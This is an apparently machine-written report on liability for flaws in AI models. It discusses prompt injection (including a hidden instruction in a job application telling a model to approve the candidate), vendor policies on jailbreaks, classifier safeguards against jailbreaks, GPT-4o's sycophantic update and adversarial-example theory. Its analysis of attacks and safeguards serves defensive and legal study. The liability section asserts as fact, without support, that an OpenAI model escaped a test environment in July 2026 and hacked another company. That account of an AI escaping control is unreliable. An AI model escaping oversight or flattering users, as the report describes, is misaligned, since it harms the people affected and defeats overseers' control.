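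But that statute concerns what the attacker did, and a product can be inadequate even if attacking it was not a crime. Musser's counterexample is software that ships with the default password "admin". An attacker who types it in gets access exactly as the developer would expect, but Musser still considers this clearly a vulnerability, and default passwords are among the first things Dempsey would ban. The CVE Program's definition also covers violations of an implicit security policy. The missing gate may show that fooling a model is not hacking, but it has little bearing on whether the developer could have made the model harder to fool.

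A related argument is that everyone expects models to make mistakes. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, use the example of a spam filter. A report that one unwanted email got through is of little use, and even thousands of them may call for only an update to the training data. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy procedure for getting past the filter. This distinction seems sensible, and it still leaves developers responsible for many flaws. Cattell and colleagues add that some failures are unacceptable to a developer even once.

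### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

David C's case against treating prompt injection like SQL injection is the best version of this view for language models. Developers combine their own instructions with outside material in a single prompt, which the model processes as one sequence of tokens. They then treat its response as if there were a firm boundary between the instructions and the outside material. For example, a recruiter's system might ask a model to score a job application in which the applicant might have hidden a sentence telling the model to approve the candidate.

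David C suggests thinking of a "confused deputy" rather than code injection. A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its access. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" because developers can reduce the risk and probably never remove it.

This argument is about the technology, so it applies even to a developer that did everything right. David C still offers developers plenty of advice. They can train models to give instructions priority over anything in the data that looks like an instruction. They can mark outside material as data, which Microsoft found makes injection harder. They can log what the model does and look for failed attacks, because an attacker will probably need several attempts. Most importantly, they can limit the damage with ordinary code. For example,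 a model that reads email from strangers should not have access to tools that those strangers aren't allowed to use.

David C is wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He is also wary of filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways. Some measures are therefore better than others, though none is complete. He also fears a repeat of the wave of breaches that followed SQL injection if developers build models into most applications without planning for prompt injection. This warning implies that developers' choices affect the outcome.

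### Which reports vendors accept

Vendors face this question when they invite outsiders to report vulnerabilities, often for a reward. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They found that 36 percent had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities of any kind, and only 48 vendors (18 percent) mentioned flaws specific to AI. Those 48 treated different categories of flaw very differently. The categories include jailbreaks, which get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

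| Kind of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Data poisoning (harmful examples in training data) | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

Some vendors gave reasons for their exclusions that fit this view. Google wrote that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible", and OpenAI wrote that some issues "cannot be fixed directly". But Piao and colleagues found only two vendors that excluded flaws because a patch was impossible. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five cited failures nobody could reliably reproduce, and four cited low risk.

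Vendors also seem to care more about who gets hurt than about whether they can fix a flaw when they decide what to exclude. If David C is right, prompt injection has no complete remedy, yet vendors accepted reports of it ten times and excluded them four times. Google noted that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session", whereas a successful prompt injection can make a model act against the person using it.

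These numbers are small, and the policies set out which reports a vendor wants and will pay for. A vendor can exclude a flaw from its rewards program and still work on it, as Google does through a separate channel for reports of abuse. Vendors also benefit from describing their products' flaws as expected behavior, so their policies are weak evidence about what they could have prevented.

### Unavoidably unsafe products

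A similar view appears in product liability law. Section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, sets out strict liability for defective products. Comment k to that section, published in 1965, makes an exception for "unavoidably unsafe" products, which, given existing knowledge, are "quite incapable of being made safe" for their ordinary use. Its main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which sometimes did serious harm. Doctors were still justified in using it because untreated rabies leads to a dreadful death.

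The exception applies only if the product's benefits justify its known risk, the maker has prepared it properly, and it comes with proper directions and warnings. The product is then not defective, and the maker is not strictly liable for the harm it does.

A developer could argue that a language model is a similar product because it is very useful and has a known risk that nobody can remove. Proper preparation might then mean vetting the training data and running the usual tests. A proper warning would describe prompt injection in enough detail for customers to plan around it. Whether the benefits justify the risk would depend on the use. A model that summarizes news articles could easily qualify, but one that reads email from strangers and can make payments might not.

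Courts have applied comment k mostly to drugs, vaccines and medical devices, and they disagree about what makes a danger unavoidable. In *Toner v. Lederle Laboratories* (1987), a case about a vaccine against whooping cough, the Idaho Supreme Court limited the exception to products for which no feasible alternative design would serve the same purpose with less risk. It also held that comment k does not protect against negligence claims. Under this approach, a model developer would have to show more than that no complete fix exists.

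The US Supreme Court took a different approach in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), which concerned a federal vaccine law whose wording echoes comment k. The majority treated the vaccine's design as given, so it considered a side effect unavoidable if it occurred despite proper preparation and warnings. The dissent would have asked whether the manufacturer could have designed a safer vaccine. If courts took a model's weights as given, almost every flaw in them would count as unavoidable. But the majority was interpreting a particular statute, which also set up a fund to compensate people injured by vaccines. No such fund exists for people injured by AI, so the Idaho court's question is fairer to ask about weights.

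### From "no complete fix" to "nothing better was feasible"

The evidence for this view mostly shows that no complete fix exists, which leaves open whether a developer could have done better. CERT/CC's note suggests that many could. CERT/CC recommended adversarial training, which it called the only well-tested defense against this kind of attack, and wrote that it "significantly increases the difficulty of attacking the model", though without guaranteeing safety. Developers who use it still train by gradient descent but include altered inputs among the examples, so they can choose what to train on even if they have to use that algorithm.

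CERT/CC also reported that the effort needed to fool a model ranged from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time. Models at both ends of that range are vulnerable in the note's sense, but far fewer attackers would bother with one that takes weeks to fool. The range covers different attacks on different systems, so it doesn't show how much adversarial training achieves. Extra effort also deters attackers less if they can reuse the result, as with a printed pattern that works on any T-shirt.

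CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warns that patches for machine learning often fix a vulnerability only partially and are expensive or reduce performance. It concludes that many systems may be inherently vulnerable, because vendors "may be unable or unwilling" to patch them. A vendor that is unable to patch its model can appeal to something like comment k, but one that is unwilling has made a decision about expense and performance, which a court can examine with Judge Hand's reasoning.

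Suppose a defense cuts an attack's success rate from 60 percent to 20 percent but raises the error rate on ordinary inputs from 2 percent to 4 percent. In a million uses, of which 1 percent are attacks, it prevents 4,000 successful attacks and causes 19,800 additional ordinary errors. The defense is worth having if a successful attack does at least five times as much harm as an ordinary error. That probably isn't true for a program that sorts holiday photos, but it almost certainly is for a face lock, where an ordinary error usually means typing a passcode and a successful attack unlocks the phone for a stranger. The same flaw, with the same partial defense, would therefore be avoidable in the face lock but not in the photo sorter.

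The CVE rules already treat attacks that flood a server with traffic in roughly this way. No server can withstand a flood of unlimited size, so the CVE Program advises against counting such attacks as vulnerabilities in themselves, but a failure to implement common defenses against them may count as one. This is a better model for weights than floating-point arithmetic, because someone can be at fault even when no secure method exists. But it depends on there being common defenses, and in 2020 CERT/CC could name only one that researchers had tested well.

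## The view that the fault lies in the developer's process or the surrounding system

Whether a developer skipped a common defense is already partly a question about the developer's conduct. On a third view, fault depends mainly on how carefully the developer tested, released and monitored the model, and on what safeguards surrounded it, so nobody has to decide whether the weights themselves are defective.

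### CrowdStrike and NotPetya

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that shut down computers in many industries. In 2017 hackers backed by the Russian state caused similar damage by slipping malware called NotPetya into accounting software made by the Ukrainian company Linkos Group. Musser puts the losses at about $10 billion in each case.

CrowdStrike appears to have rushed out its update without testing it. Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier, whom Musser cites, wrote that the failure would not have been major if the company had sent the update to 1 percent of users, then 10 percent, then everyone. If losses are proportional to the number of users affected, stopping after the first stage would have cut them from $10 billion to about $100 million. Linkos Group faced a far more capable opponent, and Musser thinks it almost certainly could not have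 kept the hackers out.

Yet nearly all current proposals for software liability, including Dempsey's, would expose Linkos Group to lawsuits but not CrowdStrike, because they require that someone exploited a vulnerability, and CrowdStrike's update caused harm without an attacker. Examining each company's conduct would lead to the more sensible result in both cases. It would also test Musser's assumption about Linkos Group, for instance by looking at how the company protected its update servers.

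AI services could have an accident like CrowdStrike's faulty update, since a developer that replaces a model's weights usually replaces them for everyone. Musser (2025), in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, calls this correlated risk. Economic losses from software also spread to third parties, and a few companies often dominate a market, so a ruinous judgment against one could leave its customers worse protected. Releasing updates in stages limits the damage from a faulty one, whoever is liable.

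### Ramakrishnan's defense of negligence

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis of liability for foundation models, the broadly trained models behind today's chatbots and AI agents. Most legal scholars who write about AI have preferred stricter rules or product liability.

Part of the argument is that a jury judges the product's design in a design-defect claim but the developer's care in a negligence claim. If a developer gave a chatbot standing instructions to put great weight on pleasing users, a plaintiff can point to that as a design choice. But nobody designs the weights themselves. Ramakrishnan thinks that when a developer releases a model with a harmful tendency because of inadequate testing, asking the jury about alternative designs is at best a roundabout way of asking about the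 testing.

Sharkey answers that choices about training data and testing can also support a product liability claim. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks the focus on a finished product distorts the significance of those choices. Ramakrishnan's objection seems overstated for models that an expert can compare on a test set, such as those that read hospital scans.

Other cases fit product liability much less well. Suppose software flags suspicious uses of a model and employees review what it flags. How much review is reasonable depends on how good the flagging is, so a jury has to judge the two together, but the employees are not part of any product. Product liability also fits poorly when a developer gives a useful but dangerous model to a customer who plainly cannot be trusted with it, because the model itself may have no defect.

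Product liability also requires a sale or some other commercial distribution. It would not cover a developer that let thieves steal its weights, or harm from a model used only internally, but negligence can cover both. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, with no sale involved.

Ramakrishnan adds that product liability developed around consumers and can neglect everyone else. One appeals court dismissed a claim against a fertilizer maker over a bombing, partly because the plaintiff could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. That test ignored the expectations of the people hurt by the bomb, who were not farmers. Strict liability would also neglect people who benefit from a model without paying for it. A model that finds flaws in software may help defenders more than attackers, and a negligence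 case can take that into account. Ramakrishnan still allows that product liability could serve as a supplement.

### The GPT-4o update

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, shows what an inquiry into a developer's conduct would examine. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By this report's definitions, this was a flaw rather than a vulnerability because no attacker was involved, but it raises the same question of what the developer should have caught.

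In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes one of its own model updates, which combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One change added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

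OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because of the good test results, despite the testers' impressions, and later described this as the wrong call.

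The user trial was weak evidence on this point. People tend to like being agreed with, so a sycophantic model could easily do well in a test of whether users like it.

This flaw meets all four parts of the test for avoidability. Researchers had published work on sycophancy in language models by 2023, and OpenAI had discussed the risk internally. OpenAI had a better alternative, which was to keep the previous version. A dedicated evaluation would probably have found the problem. The flaw also resulted from OpenAI's choices about the training signals and the release. A design-defect claim might also succeed, with the previous version as the alternative design, so the case does not show that negligence is the only way to address flaws in weights. But OpenAI's process explains why the flaw reached users, which a comparison of the two versions would not.

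Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and block launches over behavior problems even when its measurements were imperfect. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes. Given these commitments, another developer that released a sycophantic model today without testing for sycophancy would have much less excuse than OpenAI did, just as Christey judged old mistakes more harshly than new ones.

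### Safeguards outside the weights

OpenAI could withdraw the update because it ran the model on its own computers. The same control lets a developer put safeguards around a model. Anthropic described such a system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). One classifier checks what the user sends, and another checks the main model's answer during generation and can stop it partway. To train them, Anthropic wrote rules in ordinary language about permitted and forbidden content, then used a language model to generate many examples of each. When the rules change, Anthropic can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

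Anthropic tested the system with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also required 23.7 percent more computing power and raised the share of ordinary requests that the system refused by 0.38 percentage points.

A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), needs much less computing power. A simple check of the main model's internal activity screens every conversation, and a more computationally demanding classifier examines only the suspicious ones. Anthropic reported that this used one-fortieth of the computing power of a version that examined every exchange in full, and that the system refused 0.05 percent of real traffic. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly any forbidden question.

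These results are good evidence that a court should judge the whole system. The main model had the same weights with and without the original classifiers, so a court that examined only those weights would find the same flaw whether the product failed 86 percent of the time or 4.4 percent.

The classifiers are also models, and they sometimes fail. At a 4.4 percent failure rate, an attacker with 100 independent tries would have about a 99 percent chance of at least one success. Real tries are not independent, and a developer that monitors its service can close the attacker's account long before the hundredth try. Still, in a public challenge in February 2025, four participants got past the original system on all eight levels. The safeguard also only blocks forbidden subjects, so it would not keep a car from misreading a stop sign.

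A developer that releases its weights openly loses this defense, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the classifiers. The developer also cannot monitor use, close accounts or recall a bad version. Any remaining protection must be in the weights themselves, and people who have the weights can train it away.

The conduct to judge is then the decision to release the model openly. Ramakrishnan thinks this decision can be reasonable even if some people will misuse the model, if the release helps defenders enough. Product liability almost certainly would not apply to an open release without a commercial motive, but negligence could.

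### Software development as a profession

Under ordinary negligence law, the jury decides which tests and safeguards a careful developer would use, and it may find that a whole industry is careless. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, this keeps industries from using an obviously negligent custom as a defense. In malpractice cases against doctors and lawyers, the jury decides only whether the defendant followed practices that the profession accepts, including those of a respectable minority.

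Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science, has long argued for treating software developers this way. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), Choi suggests that customary care may suit AI too because practices are changing so quickly. Choi argues that negligence of either kind focuses on the people who build AI systems, whereas product liability lets them distance themselves from the harm. Under customary care, developers would still be negligent if their practices were so plainly unacceptable that no expert was needed to say so.

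In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) is more hesitant to apply the professional standard to AI. Choi reserves it for occupations that require subjective judgment, carry a serious risk of bad outcomes, and provide a service society depends on. Software development meets these conditions, but Choi doubted in 2024 that AI had become essential, and expected that AI experts might agree on methods more easily than software developers do. Choi therefore favors strict liability for AI at first. Later, courts would apply malpractice standards where experts still have to rely on judgment, and ordinary reasonable care where they agree on methods.

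Agreement on what counts as reasonable care may take a while. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2024) describes how the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, gave up formal technical standards for most software in favor of voluntary frameworks that tolerate very different practices. Choi infers that software may have no single standard of reasonable care. In its framework for AI, NIST acknowledges a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods".

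Musser defends a malpractice standard for a different reason. Professionals can promise careful work but not a good result, and their clients cannot check whether the work was careful. Both points apply to software, which is never free of bugs and usually reaches customers without its source code. They apply at least as well to models, since a customer who had the weights would still learn little by inspecting them.

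Musser also argues that ordinary bugs are usually cheap to fix once found, so what matters is how much the developer spent on looking for them. This argument applies only partly to weights. OpenAI could undo its update quickly, but a developer that finds its model vulnerable to adversarial examples may have only partial and costly remedies. A court would then have to consider which designs were available, as well as how thoroughly the developer searched for flaws.

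Musser would let only customers, and narrow groups for whom the developer did the work, recover economic losses. This would make ruinous judgments less likely and exempt open-source developers, who have no customers in the relevant sense. It would also exclude many people whom models can hurt. If a prompt injection makes an email assistant leak a stranger's messages, the stranger is not the developer's customer and could not recover economic losses. If the exemption also covered openly released weights, it would protect the developers who have given up the most safeguards.

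Musser also acknowledges that software developers need no license, and that malpractice liability normally falls on individuals, while most developers work for large companies. Sharma (2025) objects that a new standard of care is unlikely to reform AI development without self-governing professional institutions and a change of culture among engineers.

The biggest weakness of a customary standard is that a young field may have poor customs. If few developers had tested for sycophancy before April 2025, OpenAI could have called its process customary. A jury applying a reasonable-care standard could still have asked why a company that had discussed the risk did not test for it.

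### Lipner's case for transparency

In *Incentives for Improving Software Security* (2024), Steven Lipner agrees that process matters but does not want courts to judge it. He created Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, an influential set of practices for writing secure software, and heads SAFECode, an industry nonprofit.

Since some vulnerabilities always remain, each vendor has to decide when its software is secure enough to release. Lipner thinks a detailed legal standard for this decision would soon be obsolete. For example, Microsoft's 2011 guide lists 32 errors that developers must fix, all of them errors that one tool from 2008 could report in programs written in two languages. A general standard would avoid this problem, but people would argue about what it required. Lipner predicts that a scheme like Dempsey's safe harbor would lead to an "avalanche" of lawsuits, and that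 vendors would spend money on lawyers and defensive paperwork instead of security.

Lipner preferred to build on a 2021 executive order, under which companies selling software to the US government had to attest that they followed secure development practices. Under his proposal, the government would audit vendors whose products showed a suspicious pattern of vulnerabilities. Vendors would also have to publish detailed descriptions of their development processes, so that customers could compare the processes and researchers could check whether vendors followed them.

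This could work well for models. If OpenAI had published a full list of its release tests, outsiders could have noticed before April 2025 that none of them measured sycophancy. But publication only helps if somebody reads the list and the developer cares about the reaction, and it doesn't compensate anyone who was harmed. Official requirements can also miss things. Lipner complains that the government's attestation form left out two important practices: systematically looking for possible attacks on a design, and tracing each vulnerability back to its cause.

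### When injured people cannot see the process

A person hurt by a model usually knows what the model did but not which tests the developer ran or what the results were. This is a problem for any rule that depends on the developer's conduct.

Ramakrishnan proposes a presumption that would let the jury infer negligence without further evidence if a model malfunctions in an obvious way, such as by encouraging a user to commit suicide. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. Courts could define a malfunction as behavior that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or as a violation of a clear expectation of safety.

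How much a malfunction reveals depends on how often careful developers have the same problem. Suppose half of all developers are careless, and a certain failure appears in the models of 90 percent of careless developers and 5 percent of careful ones. The probability that a developer with this failure was careless is

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05) ≈ 95 percent

If the failure appears in the models of 80 percent of careful developers, the probability is only 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.80) ≈ 53 percent. A presumption therefore makes sense for flagrant behavior that careful developers can mostly prevent, but little sense for adversarial examples if nearly every model is vulnerable to them.

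Strict liability avoids the difficulty because plaintiffs need not prove fault. Choi explains that it also pushes developers to use what they know about preventing harm. If they do not know how to prevent it at reasonable cost, strict liability only discourages them from releasing the model, which critics who think AI is not ready for the public may welcome. Ramakrishnan worries that plaintiffs would have less reason to investigate developers and publicize what they find. Negligence suits do bring out claims about how developers work. For example, the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week before launching GPT-4o in May 2024.

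Disclosure duties are another answer. Lipner's published process descriptions would help plaintiffs, though that is not their purpose. New European rules on evidence also help injured people somewhat. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that harmed someone and had failed to look for such harm, report it or employ independent evaluators. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) would treat a system's observable safety architecture as evidence of its developer's care. Such evidence would show that a filter was missing, but probably not that the developer had failed to run a test.

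All of these rules could discourage developers from looking for problems in their models. For example, OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is unusually frank, which would help anyone suing the company over it. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks the law must not only impose liability but also require developers to investigate risks before harm occurs, with independent parties able to check that they do.

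### Where the three views part

The three views give different answers to five questions. The first is whether there is a safer way to train a model. If there isn't, the case that flaws come with the method is strong, at least for adversarial examples. The second is whether developers' choices change failure rates. If similar models differ greatly in how well they resist manipulation, it is reasonable to call the worse one defective. The third is whether checks before release could find the flaw. A developer can hardly be careless for missing something that no available test would reveal, which makes hidden backdoors a hard case. The fourth is whether ordinary care prevents the flaw. If routine work such as cleaning the training data is enough, as it might be for memorization, a flaw in the weights is good evidence of a fault in the process. The fifth is what the law requires. A court may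 have to compare products, examine conduct or do both, and the same flaw could lead to liability under one rule but not another.

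## Adversarial examples: does a safer way to train exist?

The search for a safer way to train has gone on longest for image classifiers, where it produced adversarial training. A classifier trained this way can withstand most small alterations to a picture, while an ordinarily trained one withstands almost none. The method somewhat reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures, and nobody has brought the failure rate on altered ones close to zero.

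### The definition and its limits

An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. For a picture x with the correct label y, and a classifier f, it is a picture x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed. Researchers mostly measure size as either the largest change to any single number in the picture (ℓ∞) or the ordinary distance, which combines the changes to all the numbers (ℓ2).

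The most studied test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny color photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, and the usual rule allows an attacker to change each value by at most 8, written as ε = 8/255.

Such small changes can matter because there are so many of them. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Suppose a simple classifier rescales each value to lie between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and decides by the sign of the total. An attacker who shifts every value by 8/255, each in the direction that pushes the total toward the opposite sign, moves the total by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96, which could easily reverse the decision. Neural networks are more complicated, but small changes can add up in them too.

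The limit ε is a crude stand-in for "a person would hardly notice". Tape on a stop sign changes a few pixels a great deal, so it falls outside the usual limit, even though a person would still recognize the sign. Most of the results below apply only to changes inside the limit.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the training pictures. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside the formula:

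minimize over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f(θ, x + δ), y ) ]

The inner part finds the alteration δ that does the most damage to a given picture. The outer part looks for weights θ that keep the loss low even then. In practice, training repeats four steps:

1. The program takes a batch of training pictures.
2. For each picture, it holds the weights fixed and searches, in several small steps, for the allowed alteration that raises the loss the most.
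3. It updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, keeping the correct labels.
4. It moves on to the next batch and searches again, because the new weights have different weak points.

The search in step 2 might miss the worst alteration. To test this, Mądry and colleagues picked several pictures and started the search from 100,000 random points around each. The searches ended at many different alterations, but these all produced about the same loss. That is fairly good evidence that more searching of the same kind would not find anything much worse, though it doesn't rule out a cleverer attack. Shortening the search to a single step did not work when ε was large, because the network learned to handle the one predictable alteration this produced and remained vulnerable to longer searches.

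The results were impressive for 2017. A network that got 95.2 percent of CIFAR-10 test pictures right after ordinary training got 87.3 percent right after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's score fell to 45.8 percent when the strongest attack in the main tests altered the pictures. When attackers had to work from a separately trained copy of the network, the original still got 64.2 percent right. A developer that keeps its weights secret may therefore see fewer successful attacks than the 45.8 percent figure suggests.

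The method did far better on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 98.8 percent accuracy on ordinary digits and 89.3 percent on altered ones. But accuracy dropped sharply once alterations went a little beyond the limit used in training. Very small networks trained against a strong attack learned only to give the same answer for every picture.

### Certified defenses

Testing a model against attacks can only show that those particular attacks failed. Several defenses seemed to work until somebody designed a better attack. CERT/CC warned in 2020 that defenses that preprocess the input or hide the information attackers use fail once the attacker knows about them. Certified defenses instead come with a mathematical guarantee.

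The best-known one for large pictures is randomized smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible guarantee. The program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. A small alteration hardly matters amid so much noise, so it can shift the vote only slightly. If the most common answer has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, no alteration with an ℓ2 size below

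R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

can change the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 90 percent and p₂ = 10 percent, R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. For comparison, changing 1,000 pixels by 8 each is an alteration of about size 1.

Cohen and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They measured certified accuracy, the share of pictures that the smoothed classifier gets right and for which the guarantee covers every alteration up to a given size.

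| Size of alteration (ℓ2) | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These figures are from 2019, but they illustrate the trade-off well. More noise gives a guarantee against larger alterations but makes the classifier less accurate. Even the largest alteration in the table is small. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 color picture by only 4 out of 255 is an alteration of size 6.1, twice as large. This kind of noise also gives guarantees only in terms of ℓ2. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify alterations of other shapes, along with several negative results. Because the program estimates the probabilities from a sample, there is also a small chance that a certificate is wrong, though the developer can set how small.

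Smoothing is attractive to a court because a developer that uses it can state a failure rate that no attacker will exceed within the certified limit. Nobody then has to guess how good future attacks will be. But smoothing greatly reduces accuracy and requires running the classifier many times for each picture.

### Data

If theory showed that no training method could do much better than the ordinary one, developers could hardly be blamed for their models' vulnerability to adversarial examples. Four theoretical results come closest to showing this, and each concerns a different obstacle to safer training.

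Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a classification problem with two classes, each a round cloud of points in d dimensions. They set the spread of the clouds so that a single training example is enough for 99 percent accuracy on unaltered inputs. To withstand alterations of up to ε in every dimension, a classifier needs roughly ε²√d training examples. With substantially fewer, no training algorithm does much better than guessing on altered inputs. For a fixed ε, the formula gives a requirement seven times as large for a 224 × 224 color picture (√150,528 ≈ 388) as for a CIFAR-10 one (√3,072 ≈ 55).

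Photographs don't form round clouds of data points, so this doesn't prove that real classifiers need more data. Schmidt and colleagues also described a second setting, where every value is one of two extremes, as in a black-and-white drawing. There, a classifier that first rounds each value to the nearer extreme needs no extra data. They suggested that this is why MNIST is so much easier than CIFAR-10. Their CIFAR-10 results do suggest a shortage of data, though. An adversarially trained network withstood attacks on essentially all of its training pictures but correctly classified only 47 percent of new pictures under attack.

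Developers can often get more data. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, pointed out that much of the extra data needs no labels, because checking whether a classifier's answer stays the same when an input is altered doesn't require the right answer. However, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, found that in simple models like those of Schmidt and colleagues, more data can widen the gap in ordinary accuracy between adversarially trained classifiers and standard ones before narrowing it. Still, a need for data is mostly a matter of expense, which a court can weigh.

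### A conflict between accuracy and robustness

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a classification task on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, even with unlimited data.

Suppose the label is +1 or −1. One strong clue equals the label 95 percent of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also 10,000 weak clues. Each is the label multiplied by 0.03, plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so a single weak clue barely helps predict the label. But averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation to 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so the average is centered three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses this average is right 99.87 percent of the time.

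An attacker who can shift every clue by up to 0.06 can move the average of the weak clues from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier is then right only 0.13 percent of the time. The same attacker can move the strong clue only from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses that clue alone is right 95 percent of the time, with or without an attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer mixture escapes the conflict. If a classifier's ordinary error rate is δ and the strong clue is right with probability p, then

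robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

When p = 0.95, the bound is 19δ. A classifier that is 99 percent accurate can therefore have a robust accuracy of at most 19 percent, and one that is 96 percent accurate can have at most 76 percent.

Developers still have a choice in this trade-off. With ordinary training, the classifier learns to use the weak clues, while with adversarial training it learns to use the strong one. Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy by about 5 percentage points and raises robust accuracy by about 95 points. If all errors are equally harmful, the adversarially trained classifier is the better product when attacks make up more than about 5 percent of inputs.

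Photographs may not be like this. Tsipras and colleagues assumed that no classifier could be both accurate and robust, but people seem to manage both reasonably well. A year later, some of the same researchers described a very similar setting in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier does exist. Adversarial training finds that classifier, while ordinary training does not.

### Useful but fragile features

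*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that real photographs also contain weak clues, in patterns that people cannot see but that help predict the label. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps, however fragile.

In their main experiment, they chose a new label at random for each picture in the CIFAR-10 training set and altered the picture imperceptibly until an ordinary network classified it that way. They then gave the picture the new label, so one that a person would still see as a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled pictures. It got 63.3 percent right, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent for training on the original set.

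The new network could only have learned this from the alterations, since the visible content was almost unrelated to the labels. In a harder version, all the dogs were labeled as cats, all the cats as some other class, and so on, so that anything the network learned from visible content would mislead it in the test. The network still classified 43.7 percent of the test images correctly. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that correlate with cats in ordinary photographs. Different networks learn the same patterns, which helps explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another.

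In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures so that they contained mainly the patterns that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these pictures then produced a fairly robust network. This result fits poorly with CERT/CC's description of the flaw as a vulnerability in the algorithm, because only the data had changed. Developers still couldn't avoid adversarial training this way, though, because they would need an adversarially trained network to rebuild the pictures.

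Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that all adversarial examples come from such patterns, and they cite another researcher who constructed some that don't. Their result also doesn't show how much accuracy a classifier must lose by ignoring the fragile patterns. But it undermines one possible defense, that the failures are random accidents of training that nobody could anticipate. A developer that rewards a network only for ordinary accuracy should expect it to use fragile patterns.

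### Size

The last theoretical result concerns the number of weights. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how large a model must be to fit its training data smoothly, meaning that a small change in the input never causes a large change in the output. The Lipschitz constant measures this. It is the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that produced it, so a low constant means a smooth model. For n training examples in d dimensions and a model with p parameters, they proved that, leaving out constants and logarithms,

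Lipschitz constant ≥ √(nd/p)

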